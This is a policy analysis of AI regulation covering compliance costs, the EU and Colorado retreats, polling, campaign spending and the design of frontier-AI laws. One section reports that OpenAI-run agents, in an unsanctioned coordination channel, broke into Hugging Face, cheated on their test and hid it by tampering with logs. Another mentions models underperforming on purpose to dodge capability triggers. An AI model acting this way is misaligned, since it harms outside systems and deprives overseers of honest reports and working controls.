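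Rinehart objects to the averaging and prefers the figures for full compliance, since he expects that every covered business will eventually have to comply. Those figures are a reasonable upper limit but probably too high as a best guess, because the duties depend on what a business does with personal information. A business that never lets software make significant decisions about people, for example, would have little to do under the rules on automated decisions.

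The assumed wage affects the cost estimate even more than the number of businesses does. Rinehart found a market rate of $395 an hour for engineers who might do the work on automated decisions. At that rate, 360 hours for each of 52,326 businesses would cost $7.4 billion. This is 26 times the lowest figure in the table, although both estimates are for the same legal text. Rinehart considers it extreme to assume that every business would hire outsiders at that price.

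His ten-year totals are less reliable. Using the official numbers, he puts the present cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But Behnke and colleagues expected them to cost $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or less than $800 million over ten years.

There are also reasons to think the official totals were too low. They include only businesses with employees in California. According to an analysis published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, this leaves out tens of thousands of companies that sell into the state from elsewhere. Behnke and colleagues also counted only the work the new rules would require beyond existing law. A complete risk assessment usually takes several employees months, but they attributed most of that work to laws already in force.

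The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the whole package, which also required cybersecurity audits, would have cost $3.5 billion in its first year. Behnke and colleagues then used a model of the state's economy to estimate the wider effects. In the first year, businesses would invest $31 billion less, and the state would lose $50 billion of output and 98,000 jobs. In later years the estimated effect turned positive, because better security would reduce losses from cybercrime. Both opponents and supporters of the package can therefore cite the same study.

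Despite these numbers, the agency's board approved a narrower version of the rules by five votes to none in July 2025 (Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval*). The duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

### Thousands of companies or a handful

The two California duties would cost a business about $34,000 in the first year, using the middle of the range for automated decisions. Rinehart's highest figure for the RAISE Act was $283,000, more than eight times as much. But California's total would be about $1.8 billion if every covered business complied, while eight frontier developers would pay $2.3 million between them. Even at The Future Society's figure of about €1.4 million for a model of the largest size, eight developers with one model each would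 pay about €11 million. A legislator who compares totals will find the privacy rules hundreds of times more expensive, even though they cost each business far less.

A $34,000 cost is also harder for most small businesses to bear than a $283,000 cost is for a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue. A business with $1 million in revenue would spend 3.4 percent of it, compared with less than 0.06 percent for the frontier developer.

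By Olson's reasoning, a broad law should meet less organised resistance, since no business would pay for a lobbying campaign to save $34,000. But chambers of commerce and trade associations already have lobbyists and can add one more bill to their list. They also have members in nearly every legislator's district, while the frontier developers are concentrated in a few cities. An organised industry can also win special treatment within a broad law. Machinery makers, for example, got an exemption from the AI Act, while most other companies with high-risk systems mainly got more time to comply.

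This probably explains much of the difference between the two halves of the AI Act. The duties on general-purpose models affect few companies, which are mostly American and most of which have already signed the code, whereas the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, hospitals, banks and employers across Europe. California, New York and Illinois also limited their frontier laws to very large developers, and none of the three had repealed its law by December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the laws will last, because California's had been in force for less than a year and the main duties in the other two had not yet begun.

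### Was cost really the reason?

The Commission gave a different reason for the delay, saying the technical standards weren't ready. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, for instance that a high-risk system must be robust. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) notes that both the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late. Without a standard, a company has to guess what the law requires and may have to redo the work once one appears.

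But the argument about late standards is itself largely about cost. The Commission warned that the delays could significantly increase what companies spend on compliance, and the European Union's final text describes the burden as "heavier than expected". Because the standards were late, companies could no longer plan for the cost of complying.

More time would have solved the problem of late standards, but a machinery exemption and lighter duties for mid-sized companies do not make standards arrive sooner. Those changes make sense only if legislators also thought the act demanded too much of some companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it still does. She finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only bought time. If she is right, legislators will face the same demands again as December 2027 approaches.

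Worry about falling behind the United States and China is a more plausible influence on the European retreat than pressure from Washington. The Council traces the omnibus to two reports on Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to calls from national leaders to cut the burden on business drastically. International competition of this kind is another reason to care about compliance costs. Some observers attribute the retreat to the Trump administration, which had criticised the EU's technology rules and threatened tariffs over them. If that pressure had been decisive, one would expect American developers to have gained the most. But the EU kept the rules on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, and added the deepfake ban after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI.

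Federal pressure was more direct in Colorado. The 2024 act drew a federal legal challenge as well as criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the European delay among the signs of a wider worry about overregulation. But cost objections seem to have come first. Polis had reservations when he signed the act in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, and the failed attempts to amend it came before Trump's executive order of December 2025. The final European deal came only a week before Polis signed the replacement, too late to have shaped it much. Federal pressure probably helped bring about the repeal, but the law was already in difficulty.

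Compliance cost was therefore probably the main reason Colorado and the EU retreated, more because companies couldn't tell what the duties would involve than because anyone had shown that the total was too high. Colorado had no published dollar estimate, and the savings the Commission claimed were small for an economy the size of Europe's.

### The wait before a law takes effect

Legislators weakened both the AI Act and Colorado's law before the contested duties began, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. A long delay makes a law easier to pass because nobody has to pay for compliance yet, but it also gives opponents time to organise. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply two years after the act entered into force, and Colorado originally allowed about 21 months. California's SB 53, by contrast, took effect about three months after Newsom signed it.

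Veto points normally protect an existing law, as they did in Colorado in 2025, when attempts to amend the state's AI law failed. But they do not protect a law once its own supporters want to change it. With the start date approaching and no standards ready, members of the European Parliament who liked the high-risk rules could either accept a delay or let the rules begin in confusion. In Colorado, the sponsor of the original law also sponsored the narrower one.

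Companies also have more to gain from repeal before they comply than after. Behnke and colleagues expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first. A business facing a first-year cost of $34,000 would save all of it if legislators repealed the rule before it spent the money, but repeal after that would save only about $5,000 to $10,000 a year. A business that has already complied may even prefer to keep the rule, so that its competitors have to spend the money too.

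Among the frontier laws, the Illinois audit requirement is probably the most vulnerable to being weakened or repealed. It doesn't begin until 2028, and because developers would have to pay an auditor every year, they would have nearly as much reason to seek its repeal after the first audit as before it.

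## Do public concern, incidents and campaign money change what can pass?

A bill's chance of passing can change while its compliance cost stays the same. In 2026, most Americans said in polls that AI was developing too fast. That year, AI agents run by OpenAI also broke into another company's computers, and campaign groups focused on AI spent about $72 million on elections. None of this had led to a federal law by December, although the November elections may have made one more likely.

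### What people want, and what they would give up for it

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. It asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slowly", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76 percent chose "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans.

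About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Other surveys had similar results. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

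People who think AI is developing too fast may not support any particular rule or be willing to pay for one. Few polls cover these trade-offs. A Fox News poll from December 2025 came closer by making voters choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and two in ten chose rapid progress. But the question included no estimate of how much of its lead the United States might lose, so voters could choose caution while assuming that the lead was safe.

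Public support can fall sharply when people are told they would have to pay. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

A frontier AI law would cost households far less than that. If eight developers each hosted a permanent team of evaluators for $3.75 million a year and passed the whole cost on to 300 million Americans, each person would pay 10 cents a year. An audit law would probably lose few supporters if a poll question stated this price. The China objection is more dangerous to a strict bill, and the Fox News poll is only weak evidence that voters would reject it.

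### Which AI worries decide votes?

Legislators pay more attention to an opinion if it affects votes. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, cites an NBC exit poll from November in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, and voters can call several issues major, so the figure doesn't show that AI ranked above prices or health care.

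Much of the worry is also about problems other than catastrophes, such as electricity costs, which a law on frontier safety frameworks would not lower. When Politico asked people about their biggest concern, 29 percent chose higher electricity costs, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates campaigning on similar subjects and on children's use of chatbots.

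Public pressure is much stronger when people can see what they stand to lose, as local votes on data centres show. Gage counts 41 ballot measures across ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. A data centre directly affects its neighbours, who can easily organise. By Olson's reasoning, it is much harder to organise people around the risk of an AI catastrophe because that risk is spread across everyone.

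Neither party has much of an advantage on AI to defend by passing a strict law. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A politician could try to win over that last group with a strict law, but would first have to convince people that it addressed their worries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

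In July 2026 OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test their cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee.

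Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that more ambitious effort. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the message board as unsanctioned and the hack as lasting several days.

Public opinion on the speed of AI development barely moved. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February, and AP-NORC found 64 percent two months after the break-in. The polls are not strictly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75 percent, so the comparison gives no sign of an increase.

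Members of Congress responded faster. On July 23, in the week the news broke, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents and to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm" (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The incident helped to revive the shutdown requirement, an idea from SB 1047 that sponsors of the newer state bills had left out. Lieu and Moran may well have had a draft ready, since they introduced the bill within days.

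Two later bills were milder. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would have a federal agency write security standards for companies that use AI agents, though the standards would be voluntary for most of them. Senator Mark Warner proposed independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) lists several businesses that support the Stop Rogue AI Act, including the security company Palo Alto Networks. Security companies could sell more products if the bill passed, so they are the kind of private ally that Wansley recommends recruiting. But Sabin found Washington slow to respond and noted that other AI bills had made little progress.

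The break-in also led to a Senate investigation under the Republican Josh Hawley (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Other senators separately demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). At his September 30 hearing, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to testify.

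An incident can convince legislators that a risk is real and still leave them afraid to act unless China does too. The hearing did little to settle the argument about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

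#### OpenAI's change of position

The clearest change after the break-in was in what OpenAI asked for.

- In June, Altman urged lawmakers to reject approvals before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.
- In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, both connect the request to the break-in.
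- In September, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules with independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before a model's release, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports. Days later Altman said that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*.

The June and September positions may be compatible, although they look like a reversal. A gate could require a developer to complete an evaluation before release without requiring a regulator to approve the result. OpenAI had endorsed the audits in Illinois before the break-in. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* shows another source of pressure in July, when Altman and other industry leaders said they supported pacing. A company under investigation also has good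 reason to sound cooperative.

The break-in probably sped up a change that had already begun. That still affects whether a strict bill can pass, because opponents lose some credibility when the company involved in the best-known incident asks for mandatory rules.

### Two disasters that changed drug law

A larger disaster can help a stalled bill pass, as it did with American drug regulation. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt's administration proposed replacing the weak food and drug law of 1906. Makers of patent medicines fought the bill, and Congress did not finish it until 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide caused a mass poisoning in autumn 1937 that killed many children. The manufacturer had not tested whether the medicine was safe, and no law required it to. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

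Congress passed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. By then it had added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. The disaster therefore made the bill both stricter and easier to pass, whereas the usefulness-feasibility tradeoff would normally lead us to expect a stricter bill to be harder to pass.

The second disaster helped Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over high prices. By the summer of 1962, his bill had lost much of its content. That July, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more safety data.

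Three months later Congress unanimously required companies to prove that new drugs work, which meant running expensive trials. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. But even after the disaster, Congress did not pass Kefauver's proposals to lower drug prices by weakening patents.

Both cases suggest that a disaster helps most when legislators already have a bill to pass. Congress has several bills on frontier AI, but the current situation differs from those cases in other ways. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and it is hard to show voters a victim. Roosevelt and Kennedy wanted stronger drug laws, while President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". AI companies can also argue that a few months of testing would give China the lead in a strategic technology, an argument drug companies did not have.

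These two cases are also famous because laws followed. Disasters that changed nothing are easier to forget, so the two cases are little evidence of how often a disaster leads to a law. By early December, though, only about five months had passed since the break-in, less time than Congress took in 1937 and 1938, so a slow response so far doesn't prove that there will be none.

### $72 million in campaign money

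AI-focused campaign groups had spent $72.3 million as of November 6, 2026, according to Gage. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the AI industry's political influence. The table shows the main groups.

| Groups | Main funders | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive |
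| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm) | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a political liability | All their targets lost |

The $27.9 million total is probably incomplete. Gage notes that official records show $3.2 million supporting one Senate candidate, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Both sides' spending is small compared with what a strict law could cost. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost a single developer $82 million, more than both sides spent together.

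Olson's theory predicts that companies will outspend the public. The side that wants stricter rules spent more, but much of its money came from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Anthropic may want rules because it fears a catastrophe, because they would bind its rivals, or both. Either way, the spending is better evidence of a split within the industry than of an organised public.

#### Did the money work?

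The strongest evidence about the effect of campaign money comes from Public First, because it backed candidates of both parties. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, but only one of the five Republicans did. The Democratic winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and is now going to Congress. Public First backed both groups for the same cause, so the Democratic wave probably explains these results better than the money does.

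The national swing against Republicans also makes the record against the industry's allies less impressive. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim 11 wins from 11 targets, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted, so there were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat is harder to attribute to the swing.

Leading the Future had a better result in June, when Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat to Micah Lasher (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). The group had campaigned against Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. But CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* describes a crowded field, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to his defeat.

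A campaign like this could affect AI laws by frightening other legislators, even if it changed few votes. There is some evidence from Illinois that it didn't frighten them. The state's House passed its audit bill unanimously in May, while Bores was running, and Governor Pritzker signed it in July, two weeks after Bores lost. Members of Congress may be easier to frighten because their elections are more expensive.

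### What the November elections changed

Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to the law firm WilmerHale, with a few races still undecided. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. It predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas about how federal agencies are handling AI, closer scrutiny of how companies test and monitor their models, and much more legislation. Oversight is more likely than new laws because it doesn't need the president's approval. It could also make strict bills easier to pass if it uncovers incidents that companies have kept quiet.

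In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the newsletter Transformer the day after the elections, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to include mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. He argues that Democrats will have less need to compromise and that legislators will be less afraid of the industry's campaign groups after those groups' losses.

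Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victory partly to voters' anxiety about technology. The disagreement matters because legislators have more reason to spend time on AI if they believe the issue won them the election.

The elections removed one obstacle to stricter AI rules, since Mike Johnson will no longer control what reaches the House floor, but Trump can still veto a bill. In Tsebelis's model, the veto player least willing to accept strict rules determines how strict a law can be, so replacing members of Congress who were already more willing than Trump doesn't make a stricter law possible. That would require Trump to change his mind or Congress to override his veto.

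Trump might change his mind about AI regulation. Hashim argues that Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for the result, while AI companies soften their opposition to regulation. Only 31 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of his handling of AI, which gives him another reason to reconsider. But he said in September that AI needed no guardrail except himself, so signing an approval rule would be a large reversal. A milder law, or one attached to a budget he wants, seems more plausible.

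Overriding a veto would be difficult even with the new majorities. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Reaching 60 votes in the Senate would take only five Republicans, but the president could still veto the bill.

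## How can a law protect more at lower cost?

A bill's sponsors can't change the president's mind, but they can lower compliance costs by revising the text. Two bills that reduce catastrophic risk equally may cost very different amounts, mostly because they cover different companies. The wording of the duties, their start date and the choice of inspector also affect the cost.

### One audit duty, two groups of companies

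Suppose an AI audit costs $200,000 a year, a made-up price. One bill requires audits for ten large frontier developers, and another requires them for 10,000 firms that use AI. Suppose also that the chance of a $100 billion AI catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, and that 90 percent of this risk depends on what the developers do and the rest on what the firms using AI do. Auditing either group prevents a tenth of the risk that depends on that group.

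| | Ten developers | 10,000 firms that use AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total cost per year | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Expected catastrophic harm prevented per year | $9 million | $1 million |
| Companies with a reason to object | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average number per US House district | 0.02 | 23 |

The broad bill costs a thousand times as much and prevents a ninth as much harm. Even if half of the risk depended on the users, auditing them would cost $2 billion and prevent $5 million of expected harm. At $10,000 per audit, the users would still pay $100 million.

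The financial incentive to fight the two bills differs as much as their cost. If a campaign to defeat either bill costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, the ten developers would need five years of saved audit fees to recover it. The 10,000 firms would recover it in two days, and a trade association could raise the money by collecting $1,000 from each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why auditing users would do so little about catastrophes. Dean Ball is the critic of SB 1047 mentioned earlier, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. They argue that some of the worst dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, arise while a developer trains a model, and that its users can rarely detect or fix them. Their example of a burdensome rule for users is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans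 and impact assessments for AI that affects important decisions such as hiring. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

HB 1709 was about discrimination, which the table doesn't cover, and auditing users may be worthwhile for reducing it. A sponsor who wants to address both problems would probably do better with two bills, so that opposition to the expensive one doesn't block the cheap one.

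### Why computing thresholds go out of date

A narrow law needs a threshold that separates the developers it covers from everyone else. Most AI laws use training computation, which a developer can estimate before training starts, so it knows early which duties it will have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, says that companies running computing centres may be able to check the figure. In practice, regulators rely on what developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

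A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers use more computing power. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, up from two in April 2025. Epoch AI had listed only three such models by May 2026, so the forecast may be too high. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep costs steady, but a dangerous model could stop being covered only because another developer had trained a much larger one.

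A fixed threshold also misses some capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Developers can also give a finished model more computing power while it works on an answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, although many of these techniques eventually stop helping.

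Better training methods make the problem worse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold for heavier duties.

The California report therefore recommends using computation only as a cheap first filter, and letting officials change both the threshold and what it measures. But Ball feared that a regulator could move the threshold under SB 1047. This power makes a law last longer, but it also gives opponents another reason to fight the law. A legislature could limit the power by allowing changes only within a fixed range, or by having each change expire unless legislators confirm it.

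### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

Their case is partly about administrative cost. A computing threshold raises hard questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. States may answer these differently. Developers also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, which regulators then have to investigate. Defining a "new model" is difficult too because, according to Ball, developers update their models almost weekly. If every update counted, a developer would write about 50 reports a year, compared with four if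 it reported quarterly on the whole company.

They also argue that much of the risk doesn't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a research discovery, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safety depends on their daily operations. By contrast, regulators can reasonably approve medicines one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

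A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry.

A company's revenue is easy to verify but is a poor guide to what the company trains. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year on training and sells almost nothing would be exempt from most duties in California and New York, but the $1 billion spending test would cover it. The California report warns that general measures of company size can also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending avoids that problem.

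| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations in SB 53 | Before training | Models made capable in other ways |
| Cost of one model | $100 million in SB 1047 | Before training | Capable models that are cheap to train |
| Company's AI spending | $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan | When it sets its budget | Capable developers with small budgets |
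| Company's revenue | $500 million in SB 53 | At the end of the year | Rich start-ups with few sales |
| Dangerous abilities | Developers' own safety frameworks | After testing | Abilities that the tests don't find |

The state laws combine two of these measures, computation and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar mixture, in which a company comes under the law because of its model but the duties apply to the whole company. This is a sensible intermediate step. Combining measures is probably also easier to defend politically, because a sponsor can tell both small companies and large non-AI companies that they are exempt.

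### Small developers can pose large risks

Any threshold based on money can miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The California report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. Such thresholds miss more developers as costs fall. Ball expects an expensive ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so one that costs $1 billion today might cost $10 million in two years.

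Tiered duties like those in the FRONTIER Act partly close the gap, since even a small frontier developer would have to report incidents and describe its models. Exempting small developers from the heavier duties matters because the team of evaluators priced earlier would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 7.5 percent of that revenue, compared with 0.75 percent for a company at the $500 million threshold. Other fields also use tiers: American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny, and businesses with ten or fewer employees are exempt from keeping some workplace injury records.

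Size tiers set a company's duties by its ability to pay, but the danger depends on what its models can do. A small developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would still have only the lightest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would also help against foreign and illegal models.

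### Duties that begin when a model becomes dangerous

A law could instead reserve its most expensive duties for models with dangerous abilities, whoever built them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each already have a safety framework under which certain abilities trigger stronger security and limits on release.

A law could cost much less if it required strict security only for models that tests show to be dangerous. Suppose that strict security costs $50 million per model and that 81 models exceed 10^26 operations, the median forecast for the end of 2028. Protecting all of them would cost about $4 billion. Testing each one for $1.5 million, and then protecting only five found to be dangerous, would cost about $370 million, less than a tenth as much.

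That figure depends on the tests finding all five, and developers would have an incentive to let the tests miss some. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a law would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities or disclosing them. The law might also apply too late, since a dangerous ability may appear during training, before anyone has tested for it. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, adds that a trigger can be too vague to apply or so specific that developers can game it, for example by making a model underperform on the test. Independent testers would help with the incentives, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build.

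A more robust design requires outside testing of every model above a computing threshold and applies the expensive duties only to those that do badly. Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his call for qualified third parties to test such models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards. Developers could not then avoid the strict duties by not testing, but they would also have to pay to test harmless models.

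Leicht also objects on political grounds that legislators get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years, particularly when voters are paying attention. Mandatory testing from the first day would give the sponsor something to show them. But companies have less to complain about when a duty has not yet cost anyone anything.

### Broad principles or detailed rules?

A law can set principles, which state an aim such as making frontier AI safe and secure, or rules, which require a specific action such as running a particular test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that rules are easier to enforce than principles and give companies more certainty, but that they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles, such as SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, adapt better to new technology.

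Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that safety methods are still immature, that developers know the most about improving them, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They say a law should rely more on rules if these assumptions are wrong.

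That last assumption is reasonable for a frontier developer with a large legal department, but much less so for a hospital or a small employer. Colorado's open-ended duty of care covered thousands of such organisations and didn't last, while California's flexible framework duty applies to a handful of developers and is still in force. Flexible duties probably work best in narrow laws.

Flexible duties can also fail by letting companies comply only on paper, for instance by following an undemanding framework. The California report calls this "transparency washing". It also describes "null compliance" with an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them. Clear thresholds solve that problem but don't prevent transparency washing.

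Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to prevent empty compliance, and oversight is the expensive part of their proposal. SB 53 has the flexible duties but little of the oversight, which keeps the law cheap and probably reduces its protection. As a modest improvement, an outside expert could publish an opinion on each framework's quality, as well as on whether the company follows it. That would add $2 million a year for ten developers, using the made-up figure of $200,000 each.

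### Reusing paperwork and starting later

When jurisdictions require the same work, they can accept each other's documents. Suppose ten states each require a $1 million audit. A developer would pay $10 million for ten audits, but about $1.2 million if nine states accepted the tenth state's audit and each charged $20,000 to process it. The public would lose little, since a tenth audit of the same practices is unlikely to find much. The savings are smaller for today's laws in California and New York, because developers can already reuse most of their paperwork.

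If states accept each other's audits, companies may choose the state with the weakest one. A state can reduce this risk by accepting only audits that meet its own standard. California did this in SB 813, a law on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), officials must accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, provided that they also satisfy California's. States also need matching definitions, because a model that counts as a frontier model in only one state will have no audit from another state to reuse.

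A later start can also save money. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) describes AI auditing as a profession that doesn't exist yet. The Illinois delay until 2028, for example, gives auditors time to build it.

However, AI changes quickly in the meantime. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, frontier training computation doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in the roughly 18 months between the Illinois law's signature and its first audits. Opponents also gain time to seek a repeal, as they did in Colorado. Legislators can limit both problems by delaying only the duties that need preparation. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would give developers six months to engage an independent evaluator, a third of the time that Illinois allows.

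### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball would go further and let private organisations do most of the regulating. A government commission would license several of them, and each would write its own safety standards and audit the developers that joined it every year. Developers could choose one or stay out. In return for joining, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

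Ball expects competition to hold down compliance costs and produce better methods, including automated monitoring. Private regulators could also work across state lines, which would reduce duplication. The legal protection gives developers a reason to support the system, so a law creating it might pass more easily than one that only imposes duties.

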